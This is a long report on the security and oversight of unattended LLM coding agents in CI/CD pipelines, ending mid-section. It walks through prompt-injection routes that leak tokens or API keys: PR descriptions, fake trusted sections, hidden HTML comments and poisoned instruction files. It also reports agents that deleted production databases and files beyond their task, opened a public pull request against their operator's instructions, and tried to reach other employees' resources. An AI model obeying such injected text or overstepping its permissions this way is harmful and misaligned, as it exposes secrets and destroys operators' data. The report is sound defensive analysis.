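# LLM agents in CI/CD pipelines with access to team SaaS accounts: security, reliability and audit

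## How an LLM agent works inside a pipeline

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the practice of automatically building, testing and releasing software whenever its code changes. The sequence of automated steps is called a pipeline. A traditional pipeline runs fixed scripts, so the same input leads to the same commands in the same order. Many teams now add an LLM agent, which is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. The agent reads bug reports and code, chooses its own commands, and often has access to the team's accounts with online services (software as a service, or SaaS), such as the ticket tracker Linear and the chat service Slack. A schedule or an event can start the agent in the middle of the night. A run is called unattended if no person approves the agent's individual actions while it works.

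### Events, jobs and secrets

The products described below all connect to GitHub, which hosts code in repositories and offers a CI/CD platform called GitHub Actions. A workflow is a file in the repository that tells the platform which jobs to run and which events trigger them. The trigger can be someone filing an issue, pushing new code or opening a pull request (a proposed change that others can review before merging it), or it can be a schedule or an API call. Each job executes on a runner, which is a machine or container, and consists of steps. A step is either a shell script or an "action", a packaged piece of automation that many projects can reuse. GitHub explains that every workflow run on GitHub's own machines gets a fresh virtual machine, but the steps of one job share a runner and can pass data to each other through it. An agent that runs as one step can therefore find whatever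 the earlier steps left on the disk.

A job that publishes a package or calls a paid API needs a credential, which is a token, key or password that lets its holder act on an account. GitHub stores credentials as secrets, which can belong to a repository, a deployment environment or a whole organisation. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read only the secrets that its file references, and a team can require a reviewer's approval before any job can access an environment's secrets. GitHub also blanks out secret values in its logs, but does not guarantee this, because a program can transform a value into a form the filter misses.

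Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that a fork triggers, except for the repository token described below. This protection does not cover the trigger `pull_request_target`, which supplies repository secrets to pull requests from forks. For this reason, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) switched one workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` in *GitInject*, an open-source framework for attacking agents in live pipelines.

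GitHub creates a repository token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for each job. The token expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. Most events that a job causes with this token do not start further workflows, which keeps a pipeline from triggering itself endlessly. The token works only on the repository that contains the workflow, so an agent that must read a second private repository or write to Linear needs another credential, and someone has to create it and decide where to keep it.

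### The model, the harness and the tools

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into commands and API calls and enforces permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are harnesses for programming work.

A run begins when the harness sends the model the operator's instructions, the task and a list of available tools with their parameters. The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run the tests. The harness checks the request against its permissions, executes it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. To fix a failing test, the model might run the test, open the file named in the error message, edit a line and run the test again, using one call per step. The loop ends when the model returns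 a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the run hits a limit on turns, time or money.

The model gets all its information about the task from this one conversation, where the operator's prompt, a stranger's bug report and the output of a command all appear as text in the same sequence. The harness can mark some parts as more authoritative than others, and it usually loads standing instructions from a file in the repository (`CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, `AGENTS.md` for Codex). Whether the model gives the marked parts more weight depends on its training, but it cannot use a tool that the harness does not offer.

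The choice of tools therefore largely determines what a run can do. In Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, a sample workflow writes a report every morning on the previous day's commits and open issues. By default, an agent with a plain-text prompt in this product has no access to a shell or GitHub's API. The sample grants two tools, one to list commits and one to list issues, neither of which can change the code.

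For services outside GitHub, vendors commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface through which agents call tools and connectors. An MCP server sits between the agent and a service and publishes a list of operations, which the harness adds to the model's tools. A connector is an authorised link through which the agent reads from or writes to a SaaS account. Default access tends to be broad. According to Cursor's *Automations*, connecting an MCP server gives the agent every tool on that server. Anthropic includes all of a user's existing connectors, with their write operations, in each new scheduled task, and the user has to remove any connectors the task does not need.

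### Three ways to run the agent

Anthropic's Claude Code Action, OpenAI's Codex Action and Google's Gemini CLI Action each run an agent as one step of an ordinary CI job. The harness runs on the team's runner, beside a copy of the code, and the team stores the API key for the model as a GitHub secret. The team supplies nearly everything except the model, including any credentials for Slack or Linear.

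Any GitHub event, including a schedule, can start such a job, but the actions check who may cause the agent to run. On issues and pull requests, the Anthropic action fails unless the person who triggered it has write access to the repository, and on all events it rejects bots that the team has not listed. The write-access check does not apply to schedules, which have no author. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* also requires write access by default. Teams can loosen the checks in both actions, for example to review outside contributions automatically. In OpenAI's sample workflow for reviewing pull requests, one job runs Codex with read-only permission on the repository's contents, and a second job, with no agent in it, posts the result as a comment.

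Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate* introduced the action in beta, built on Gemini CLI. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* later announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free individual users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June 2026. Organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences and holders of paid API keys keep access, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). A workflow that authenticates with a paid key should therefore still be able to call Gemini CLI.

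In September 2026, a GitHub code search by Isbarov and colleagues returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that reference the Claude Code Action, 2,200 for the Codex Action and 1,600 for the Gemini CLI Action. These counts are a loose guide to use, because one repository can hold several such files, some files may never run, and the search leaves out companies' private repositories and agents that run on a vendor's own machines. The counts still show that the arrangement is common and that Anthropic's action accounts for most of what is publicly visible.

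When the agent runs **on the vendor's machines**, the team saves a prompt, a choice of repositories and a set of connectors with the vendor instead of writing a workflow file. The vendor runs the agent on a cloud machine with configured network access, variables and repositories. Anthropic's version is Claude Code scheduled tasks, first called routines, as in Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*. The web address and the API still use the old name. A task can start on a schedule (at most once an hour), on a GitHub event, or when another program sends a request with the task's own token. Organisations can also run tasks on their own machines.

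The vendor stores the authorisations for the connected accounts. A scheduled task accesses GitHub and the connectors through the linked accounts of the person who created it, and its actions there appear under that person's name. Connector traffic passes through Anthropic's servers, so the agent can write to Slack or Linear even if the environment's egress allowlist (the network destinations a run may contact) does not include them.

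Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own agents, offers a similar product called Automations, with more triggers. Besides schedules and code events, a run can start from a message in a public Slack channel, a new Linear issue, an incident in the on-call service PagerDuty or an error in the monitoring service Sentry. Outsiders have partial control over some of these triggers, since anyone who uses an application may be able to make it produce an error. Cursor is stricter with pull requests from forks and runs automations on them only after someone has merged them, because running external code with the repository's permissions is unsafe. Automations can run with the creator's authorisation or, if a team administrator chooses this, as a dedicated service account.

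GitHub Agentic Workflows runs the agent on a GitHub runner within fixed limits. A user describes the task in plain language, and a command compiles the description into an ordinary Actions workflow. The agent can be GitHub Copilot, Claude, Codex or Antigravity. It can be started by a repository event, a schedule, a manual request or an authenticated call from an outside system such as the ticket tracker Jira.

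The design is distinctive in where it keeps credentials. By default, GitHub gives the agent no secrets. A proxy holds the tokens and makes the authenticated calls, and the agent gets read-only GitHub tools and a restricted network. To change something, the agent proposes a staged write, which a separate job with its own permissions checks and applies. This is one of six layers that GitHub describes. The description covers the default configuration, and GitHub notes that custom steps and integrations need separate review. For example, the default protections don't cover a Slack step that a team adds with its own token.

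### A bug fix at 2 a.m.

An example makes these designs easier to compare. A company has one public repository for a library its customers use and several private ones for its product. At 2 a.m., a scheduled job starts an agent. The agent takes the top bug from Linear, reads the matching error report in a monitoring service, finds the code at fault and attempts a fix. It then runs the tests, opens a draft pull request, updates the ticket and posts a summary to Slack, which the team reads when they start work.

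The 2 a.m. run combines two of the uses that Anthropic suggests for scheduled tasks: a nightly pass through the issue tracker with a summary sent to Slack, and an investigation of a monitoring alert that ends in a draft pull request. The run needs the following permissions.

| Service | What the agent must read | What the agent must write |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Bug tickets and their comments | The status of one ticket, and a comment on it |
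| Monitoring service | Error messages, stack traces and details of the failed request | Nothing |
| GitHub | Code, issues and pull requests in the public and private repositories | One new branch and one draft pull request |
| Slack | Nothing | One message in the team's channel |
| The machine it runs on | The copied code and the output of commands | Edited files; it also runs shell commands |

Services grant coarser permissions than this. To push one branch, the agent needs write access to the repository's contents, which also covers other branches unless GitHub rules protect them. Anthropic's scheduled tasks push to branches with the prefix `claude/` unless prompted otherwise, and the company refers users to GitHub's branch protection for firmer control. In Cursor's product, an agent with permission to post in public Slack channels can also read them.

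The company could build the run in any of the three ways. A step in a CI job would need extra secrets for Linear, Slack and the monitoring service. It would also need them for every repository except the one where the workflow lives, because the repository token covers only that one. A hosted task could use connectors that an employee has already authorised, which is less work and gives one run access to all of them. A GitHub Agentic Workflow would propose the pull request and leave a separate job to create it, while the links to Linear, Slack and the monitoring service would need the separate review that GitHub asks for.

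### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The 2 a.m. agent has to read text that the company did not write. An error report may contain whatever a user typed into a form just before the failure. The ticket may include a customer's complaint, and anyone can open an issue on the public repository.

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the agent follows as if it came from its operator. Isbarov and colleagues give the example of a pull request whose description contains an instruction for the reviewing agent to first run a certain `git` command and paste the output into its comment. The standard action that copies code onto a runner stores the repository token, lightly encoded, in git's local configuration, so the output contains a working credential. On a public repository, anyone can read the comment. The attacker doesn't need a company account or a conventional software flaw,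 only an agent that follows the injected instruction. Such text can't be reliably filtered out beforehand because genuine bug reports also contain commands to run and steps to follow.

How much damage a successful injection can do depends on what else the agent can access and do. The best-known rule of thumb, which Isbarov and colleagues credit to Simon Willison, is the "lethal trifecta" he described in a June 2025 blog post: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an outsider can write an instruction that gets the agent to fetch private data and send it out. If any one is missing, the outsider cannot complete the theft. GitHub uses the same scheme to explain Agentic Workflows, where private data means secrets and credentials, untrusted content means issues and pull request comments, and outbound access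 means web pages, APIs and writes.

The trifecta is a test for data leaks, which are only one possible result of prompt injection. Isbarov and colleagues call it the precondition for prompt injection attacks, but one of their own experiments involved no data theft. In that experiment, a pull request included a file with instructions to ignore a class of security flaw, and the reviewing agent did not report a flaw that it had reported when the file was absent. An agent with no access to private data and no outside connection could fail in the same way.

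The 2 a.m. agent meets all of Willison's conditions. It can read the private repositories, it reads error messages that strangers can influence, and it can write to Slack and GitHub. Blocking its access to unknown websites would not be enough to cut off outward communication. If the bug is in the public library, anyone on the internet can read the draft pull request that the agent is allowed to open.

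## Running without a person to approve each step

A run is unattended when nobody is present to refuse the agent's actions while it works, such as when it opens a pull request at 2 a.m. People may still have chosen its permissions the day before, and they may review its results in the morning.

Autonomy is a separate matter, because it describes how much an agent decides for itself. An autonomous agent can plan and carry out an hour's work while its user watches, and it can stop to ask before it deletes something. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users tended to let the agent work instead of approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. A person could supervise a run that starts at night in the same way. When a program starts one of Anthropic's scheduled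 tasks, it gets back a link through which a person can watch the run live. The run would still be unattended, since the agent would not wait for that person's consent, but that person could interrupt it.

An ordinary build script also runs with nobody watching, but a colleague can read its commands beforehand and find out what it will do. An agent's workflow file contains a prompt and a set of permissions, so a colleague can learn from it what the agent could do, but not which actions it will take on a given run.

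### What has to replace the approval prompt

Under manual approval, the harness asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. This was Claude Code's general default when Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The prompt halts the run and shows the proposed action to someone who knows the task's purpose. That person can refuse, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request.

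Anthropic's scheduled tasks have no approval prompts during a run. Without a person checking each step, the harness becomes the security boundary, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. The team therefore has to decide what to allow in advance, when it configures the task and chooses the connectors.

People seem reluctant to decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked participants to write standing rules for an agent, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In an unattended run, there is nobody to ask, so each of those rules has to become "allow" or "never". Yan's participants had no professional software background and supervised everyday tasks such as email and payments.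 Developers may be more decisive, but they have to make the same choice about more technical permissions.

The run also needs a stop condition. Anthropic advises users to state the task and the criteria for success in the prompt, and Cursor suggests stating when the agent should open a pull request, comment or do nothing. For the 2 a.m. run, the prompt could tell the agent to give up after three failed attempts, or as soon as the fix would require a change to the database. Such instructions are useful, but the agent may not follow them. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. OpenAI also reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. The harness or the CI platform should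 therefore enforce any important limit, so that it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

Finally, somebody has to find out when a run goes wrong. If an MCP server rejects an automation's credentials, Cursor continues the run without that server's tools and records the failure on a page. If the 2 a.m. agent's login to the monitoring service had expired, it would attempt the fix without the error report, and the resulting pull request might look normal. The failure should therefore be sent as an alert, not just recorded, to a named person who has the authority to stop the schedule and knows that this is their job.

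### Limits on time and money

A time limit matters more with persistent models. OpenAI describes one that spent an hour on an obstacle where earlier models had given up. A spending cap similarly limits the loss from a run that keeps calling the model without making progress, or that fills each request with ever longer command output.

A per-run spending cap does not limit the number of runs. With a cap of $5, an application error that triggers 400 runs overnight could cost $2,000, even if every run stays within its limit. An outsider can also use up the budget without prompt injection, by repeatedly causing the triggering event. On Anthropic's service, each matching GitHub event starts its own session, so two updates to one pull request produce two runs. A caller gate helps against strangers on GitHub, but not against an application fault that keeps generating new errors.

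Limits on the number of runs address this, but they have drawbacks. Anthropic caps daily runs per account and, during the research preview, also caps GitHub events per hour, dropping any excess until the window resets. After the daily cap, organisations that have enabled extra usage pay for further runs, while Anthropic rejects everyone else's. A flood of events therefore leads to either a large bill or an outage. All of an employee's recurring tasks share the same daily allowance, so a busy afternoon of pull requests could use it up and prevent the 2 a.m. bug fix from starting. Cursor bills either the creator of an automation or the team's shared pool, which determines whether the creator's or the team's other work is at risk.

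Teams therefore need spending caps per run and per day, and an alert well before the daily cap is reached. These do little to prevent damage. A call that deletes a database costs almost nothing, so it wouldn't trigger a cap, and a cap that ends a run between two writes can leave a ticket marked as fixed with no pull request.

### Harm without an attacker

The lethal trifecta assumes an outside attacker, but agents also cause damage without one. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 such cases. Cyera sells a product for controlling agents, and we can't tell how common the problem is from its count without knowing the total number of runs. The individual cases are more informative because they involve different failures that different safeguards would have helped with.

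Some failures are mistakes, in which the agent tries to do the assigned task but gets a fact wrong. In the benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents that had to delete an irrelevant file did not check which other files depended on it, and deleted the wrong one. Claude Opus 5 made the same kind of error in July 2026, when it mistook a production database for the test database and wiped it, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data.

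TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a case from September 2026. A developer asked an agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The agent's test folder contained 614 links to the live folders. When the agent cleared the folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored contents of the Git history. The developer had no remote copy. This account rests on a Reddit post that is no longer online, so it deserves some caution.

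In a better-documented case, an ordinary session became unattended simply because the user went to lunch. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He returned to a message that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He got the files back from Dropbox. In each of these cases, recovery depended on copies the agent had not destroyed.

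#### Doing more than the task requires

An agent can also understand its task correctly and then do something nobody asked for. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action as one that the prompt does not authorise, explicitly or by implication, and that either changes something (a file, a process, a network connection, the Git history) or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as the folder with the user's SSH keys. Unauthorised reads of files outside those locations do not count, and neither do plans that the agent never carries out.

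In one of their scenarios, the agent has to tidy a folder containing two files of obvious rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four products they tried also deleted the credentials.

Qu and colleagues ran 500 scenarios in about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took overeager actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, stayed between 0.2% and 4.5%. The harness made more difference than the model. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the harness. A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks across 10,000 runs. Both benchmarks use scenarios that contain a temptation, so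 these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary nightly job would go wrong, but they show that choosing a good model is not enough. OpenHands's low rate may be partly due to asking before it continues, and an unattended run would lose that benefit.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. On matched scenarios, Claude Code's rate was 0.0% when the prompt included a passage stating what the user consented to and 17.1% when it did not. Adding such a passage is free and worthwhile. Qu and colleagues treat the result mainly as a measurement problem, because an agent with an explicit list can check its actions against the text instead of working out the boundary. The passage may therefore offer little protection against an action its writer did not anticipate.

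In the best-known early case, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task (Qu and colleagues). It must have had write access to live data. The best-documented case involves PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. According to Railway, which hosted the database, the agent was working on something unrelated when it found a Railway token on the user's machine and decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

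The token the agent used gave it access to everything in the account. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains. The call that deleted the production data also deleted the volume's backups, and the newest copy Crane could use was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

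Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but Abdelwahab also concedes a fault in the service. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. The agent went beyond its task, but the database was lost because the token's scope allowed the deletion and the API didn't delay it.

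#### Following the wrong instruction

An agent can also correctly carry out a wrong instruction. Suppose the top ticket in Linear asks for the removal of an unused price table, but a customer has started using the table since someone wrote the ticket. The agent running at 2 a.m. removes the table, and all the tests pass. Neither a better model nor a narrower interpretation of the task would have helped, because the error is in the ticket. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) mentions that a well-meant request may also leave the exact target or scope open.

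An agent can also receive conflicting instructions. OpenAI was evaluating an internal model, built for long tasks, on a public benchmark in which participants compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions ask participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and opened a public pull request, although OpenAI had designed the sandbox to block external access. The benchmark's instructions were sensible for human participants, and nobody had planted them to mislead the agent.

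OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and restored limited access only after changing the training and adding monitoring. A backup could not have undone the disclosure. The 2 a.m. agent has permission to write to both Slack and GitHub, so it could make a similar mistake without bypassing any barrier.

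### The argument for human approval

Most of these cases suggest requiring a person's approval before the agent acts. An approver would surely have stopped the agent from deleting the database, provided they saw the relevant facts, read them and answered in time.

Approval prompts often leave out facts the user needs to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that damaged files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, users approved a prompt that gave them too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the designs in use and concludes that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line, which is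 about the least informative option.

More detail about the command would not always help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the command, for example in what the agent did ten minutes earlier. OpenAI likewise concluded from its incidents that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. In the PocketOS case, an approver would have needed to know that the volume identifier in the request belonged to the production database.

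People often miss dangerous commands in permission prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone doesn't show whether people read the prompts. Anthropic therefore ran a test in which it swapped a dangerous command into a routine prompt. Hyrax reports that 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) caught it. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier caught 89% of them.

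Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with that classifier, so independent replication would be useful. But other work is consistent with them. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, users had switched on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

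Cutting the number of prompts to reduce fatigue does not by itself make people refuse the right actions. Yan had 113 people supervise the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked about every action blocked more of this overreach than those who had written standing rules, by 20.1 percentage points, so per-action approval can evidently work when there are only 18 decisions to make. The participants with standing rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average, but they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in their group.

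An approval prompt that appears at 2 a.m. either waits until morning or wakes someone who is unlikely to read it carefully. Letting the agent proceed while someone watches is no substitute for approval when damage happens quickly, as in the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

Automated review is available at any hour, and Anthropic has made it the default for several of its plans. According to Hyrax, it remains optional for Enterprise customers and for use through the Claude API, so teams that run the agent in their own pipelines should not assume they have it. It also makes errors. Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic benchmark in which the system missed 17% of real overeager actions, and Anthropic's warning that it does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic says the classifier may allow a risky action if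 the user's intent is ambiguous or if it knows too little about the environment. A classifier would also find the volume identifier hard to judge.

OpenAI's new monitor examines the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low-severity, though one was a failed attempt to log in to other employees' computing resources. At night, a pause prevents further damage without anyone having to respond immediately, but a false alarm leaves a bug fix unfinished.

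### When to ask for approval

A team can place a person at different points in the process instead of having them approve everything or nothing. Each placement misses different problems in the 2 a.m. run.

| Point of approval | What the person judges | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The saved prompt, the connected accounts and the permissions | The agent misreads the ticket, or does something unexpected within its permissions |
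| Before each risky action | A single command or API call | Nobody answers, or someone approves without understanding the effect |
| Before merge | The complete code change and the test results | Ticket updates, messages and commands have already taken effect |

People appear to take approval before a run more seriously than approval of each step during it. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes but only 3% of individual prompts. The figures are not strictly comparable, since a user may reject a plan simply because it's a poor solution, but they suggest that people consider a plan more carefully than each command in a long series. In a scheduled run, though, the agent chooses the ticket after everyone has gone home, so nobody sees a plan for that particular bug. The team instead approves the range of possible actions beforehand.

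Requiring approval before risky actions works better when those actions are rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets three hundred, and argues that the second can produce a worse outcome despite more oversight. Sandboxing can reduce the number of requests. Anthropic reports that automatic approval within a sandbox reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites this figure but cautions that someone must configure the sandbox correctly.

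Review before merge suits the bug fix best, because a developer would look at the code anyway and can do so in the morning. The reviewer also sees any stray edits, which matters because the misbehaviour in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* often did not show up in tests of the finished task. A larger review load can weaken this check, and Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Automated approval can weaken it too. Cursor offers an agent that can approve low-risk changes, and if a team uses it on another agent's output, code could reach the main branch without a person having looked at it.

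Requiring approval for every action removes the benefit of automation, because an overnight run that stops at its first command gets nothing done before morning. Review before merge largely avoids this problem, since the agent can do all its work and only the last step waits. For destructive actions, Railway's 48-hour delay is another option. It gives a person time to object without making the agent wait for an answer.

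Such a delay cannot help with a disclosure, because readers may copy a public pull request within minutes. The company can instead let the agent prepare the change as a staged write and have a separate job publish it. If that job needs a secret from a protected GitHub environment, it waits until a reviewer approves it in the morning.

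## How outside text becomes an instruction to the agent

A stranger who has no company account and cannot edit the workflow can still try to influence the 2 a.m. run by writing text that the agent will read. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes from such text to an unwanted action. In prompt-to-agent injection, text from an issue or pull request enters the prompt and changes what the agent does with its tools. In prompt-to-script injection, the text changes the model's answer, and a later script acts on that answer. Isbarov and colleagues add config-file injection, where a pull request contains a file that the harness loads as project instructions.

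### An automatic issue labeller

Wang and colleagues explain both routes with a simplified workflow from OpenAI's public Codex repository. When someone opens an issue, one job runs the Codex Action with a prompt that includes the issue's title and body and asks for suitable labels. Codex returns a list of labels, and another job, which has no agent, runs a shell script that adds each label to the issue.

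GitHub inserts the issue's title and body into the prompt before the model receives it, so the model reads the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's words as one text. If the issue contains an instruction, Codex may follow it with whatever tools it has in that job, which is called prompt-to-agent injection. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how a researcher added a fake "trusted content section" to an issue and got Google's Gemini CLI Action to publish its own API key in a comment. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes another attack on the same action that began with a public issue and ended with control of a Google Cloud project.

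Taking away the agent's tools would close this route but leave prompt-to-script injection open. A stranger could still get the model to return particular labels, and the script would apply them as if the maintainers had chosen them. A wrong label does little harm by itself, but some workflows run an agent only on issues with a label that maintainers are supposed to add. A script that adds labels at a stranger's request undermines that check.

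Splitting the work into two jobs keeps write permission away from the agent, but it only protects against a manipulated answer if the other job checks every part of that answer. Google's example workflow for sorting issues with Gemini checked the labels but not the issue number, so a malicious issue could change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request. Google fixed the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw, but the researchers found more than 100 other workflows that used the example or a close variant.

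### The difference from script injection

Pipelines were vulnerable to injection before they included agents. In ordinary script injection, a workflow inserts an outsider's text, such as an issue title, directly into a shell command. GitHub inserts the title before the shell reads the line, so a title with the right punctuation can end the intended command and start another. The attacker needs valid shell syntax, and the result is the same every time. Passing the title in an environment variable and putting the variable in quotation marks reliably prevents this, because the shell then treats the title as data.

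Prompt injection needs no special punctuation, and no quotation marks are certain to make a model treat the text inside them as data rather than instructions. Wang and colleagues found that many of the vulnerable workflows they examined simply told the agent to ignore injection attempts. They do not count this warning as a safeguard, because the model reads it and the attack as part of the same text.

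The two problems can also occur together. GitHub's template for summarising new issues used to insert the model's summary into a shell command between single quotes. A single quote in the summary ended the string, and the shell treated the rest as code. An outsider could exploit this by influencing the summary, and an ordinary apostrophe could presumably break the command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary in a variable. This stops the shell from executing the summary, but an outsider may still be able to influence what the published comment says.

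### Instruction files in a pull request

Files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` tell an agent how a project works, for example how to run the tests. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent looks for these files when a session starts, and their content stays in its prompt until the session ends. An agent opens an ordinary README only when it needs to. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats both kinds of file as untrusted.

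To review a pull request, a pipeline job usually copies the code onto the runner as it would look after the merge. If the pull request adds or changes `CLAUDE.md`, the harness loads the contributor's version before the review begins. As Isbarov and colleagues point out, Anthropic's action also prompts the model to "always read and follow" the file. The contributor can therefore give instructions to the agent reviewing the pull request before any maintainer has accepted the change.

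Isbarov and colleagues argue that this weakness will outlast individual fixes because the files are only useful if the agent trusts them. That seems too pessimistic, because a harness could load the files from the main branch, which only maintainers can change, and genuine updates would take effect after the merge. Their point about the variety of files is more convincing. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from the repository, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. They did not test attacks through either, but a filter that only removes Markdown files would miss both.

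Some configuration files can cause harm without influencing the model. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes two flaws in Claude Code that the security company Check Point disclosed in February 2026. The first allowed a settings file in a repository to run shell commands at startup, before the user had said whether they trusted the project. The second allowed a project setting to redirect the agent's traffic, including its login tokens, to an attacker's server. Anthropic has patched both.

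The 2 a.m. agent starts from the main branch, so an unmerged file would not normally reach it. The file would reach it if a ticket asked the agent to finish an outsider's pull request, or if a maintainer merged the file without reading it carefully. Outside text more regularly reaches the agent through tickets and error reports.

### Who can start the agent

The Anthropic and OpenAI actions check that whoever triggers the agent has write access. This check, a caller gate, stops most strangers. The issue labeller is meant to process issues from the public, so it had to switch the check off. Its workflow file sets `allow-users: "*"`, which admits everyone.

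When a pull request comes from a fork, a workflow can use secrets other than the repository token under `pull_request_target` but not under `pull_request`. The usual advice is to run outside code under `pull_request`, so that a malicious test script has few privileges.

This advice gives less protection when the job contains an agent. An instruction file from the fork can influence how the agent uses the repository token and what it publishes in a review. The file can lead to a misleading review even if the job has no secrets.

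The advice is also inconvenient because most teams store the model's API key as a secret. Under `pull_request`, a fork's run doesn't receive the key, so the agent cannot call the model. A team that wants automatic reviews of outside contributions therefore has a reason to switch to `pull_request_target`. Isbarov and colleagues made this switch only for the Gemini workflow and left the Anthropic and OpenAI workflows on `pull_request`. Before applying the Anthropic and OpenAI results to a public repository, a team should check whether a pull request from a fork can start its agent.

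GitHub can also hold an outside contributor's run until a maintainer approves it. The agent can't start without that approval, which blocks these attacks, but an approved run is as exposed as before. The maintainer therefore has to read the contribution, including any instruction files, before approving the run.

Even a strict caller gate checks only who started the run, and that person may not have written what the agent reads. The 2 a.m. run has no caller to check. In another case reported by The Next Web, the researcher hid instructions in an HTML comment in a GitHub issue. GitHub doesn't display these comments, but the agent receives them. When a developer assigned the issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, it followed the hidden instructions. The developer was allowed to start the agent, so a caller gate would have let the run proceed.

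### How a trusted bot passed on a stranger's request

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a toolkit for building agents. Two workflows in its public Python repository used agents themselves. One ran whenever someone opened an issue, and posted an agent's analysis as a comment from the `adk-bot` account. The other had an agent write a fix and open a pull request, but started only if an owner, member or collaborator of the repository posted a particular command in a comment.

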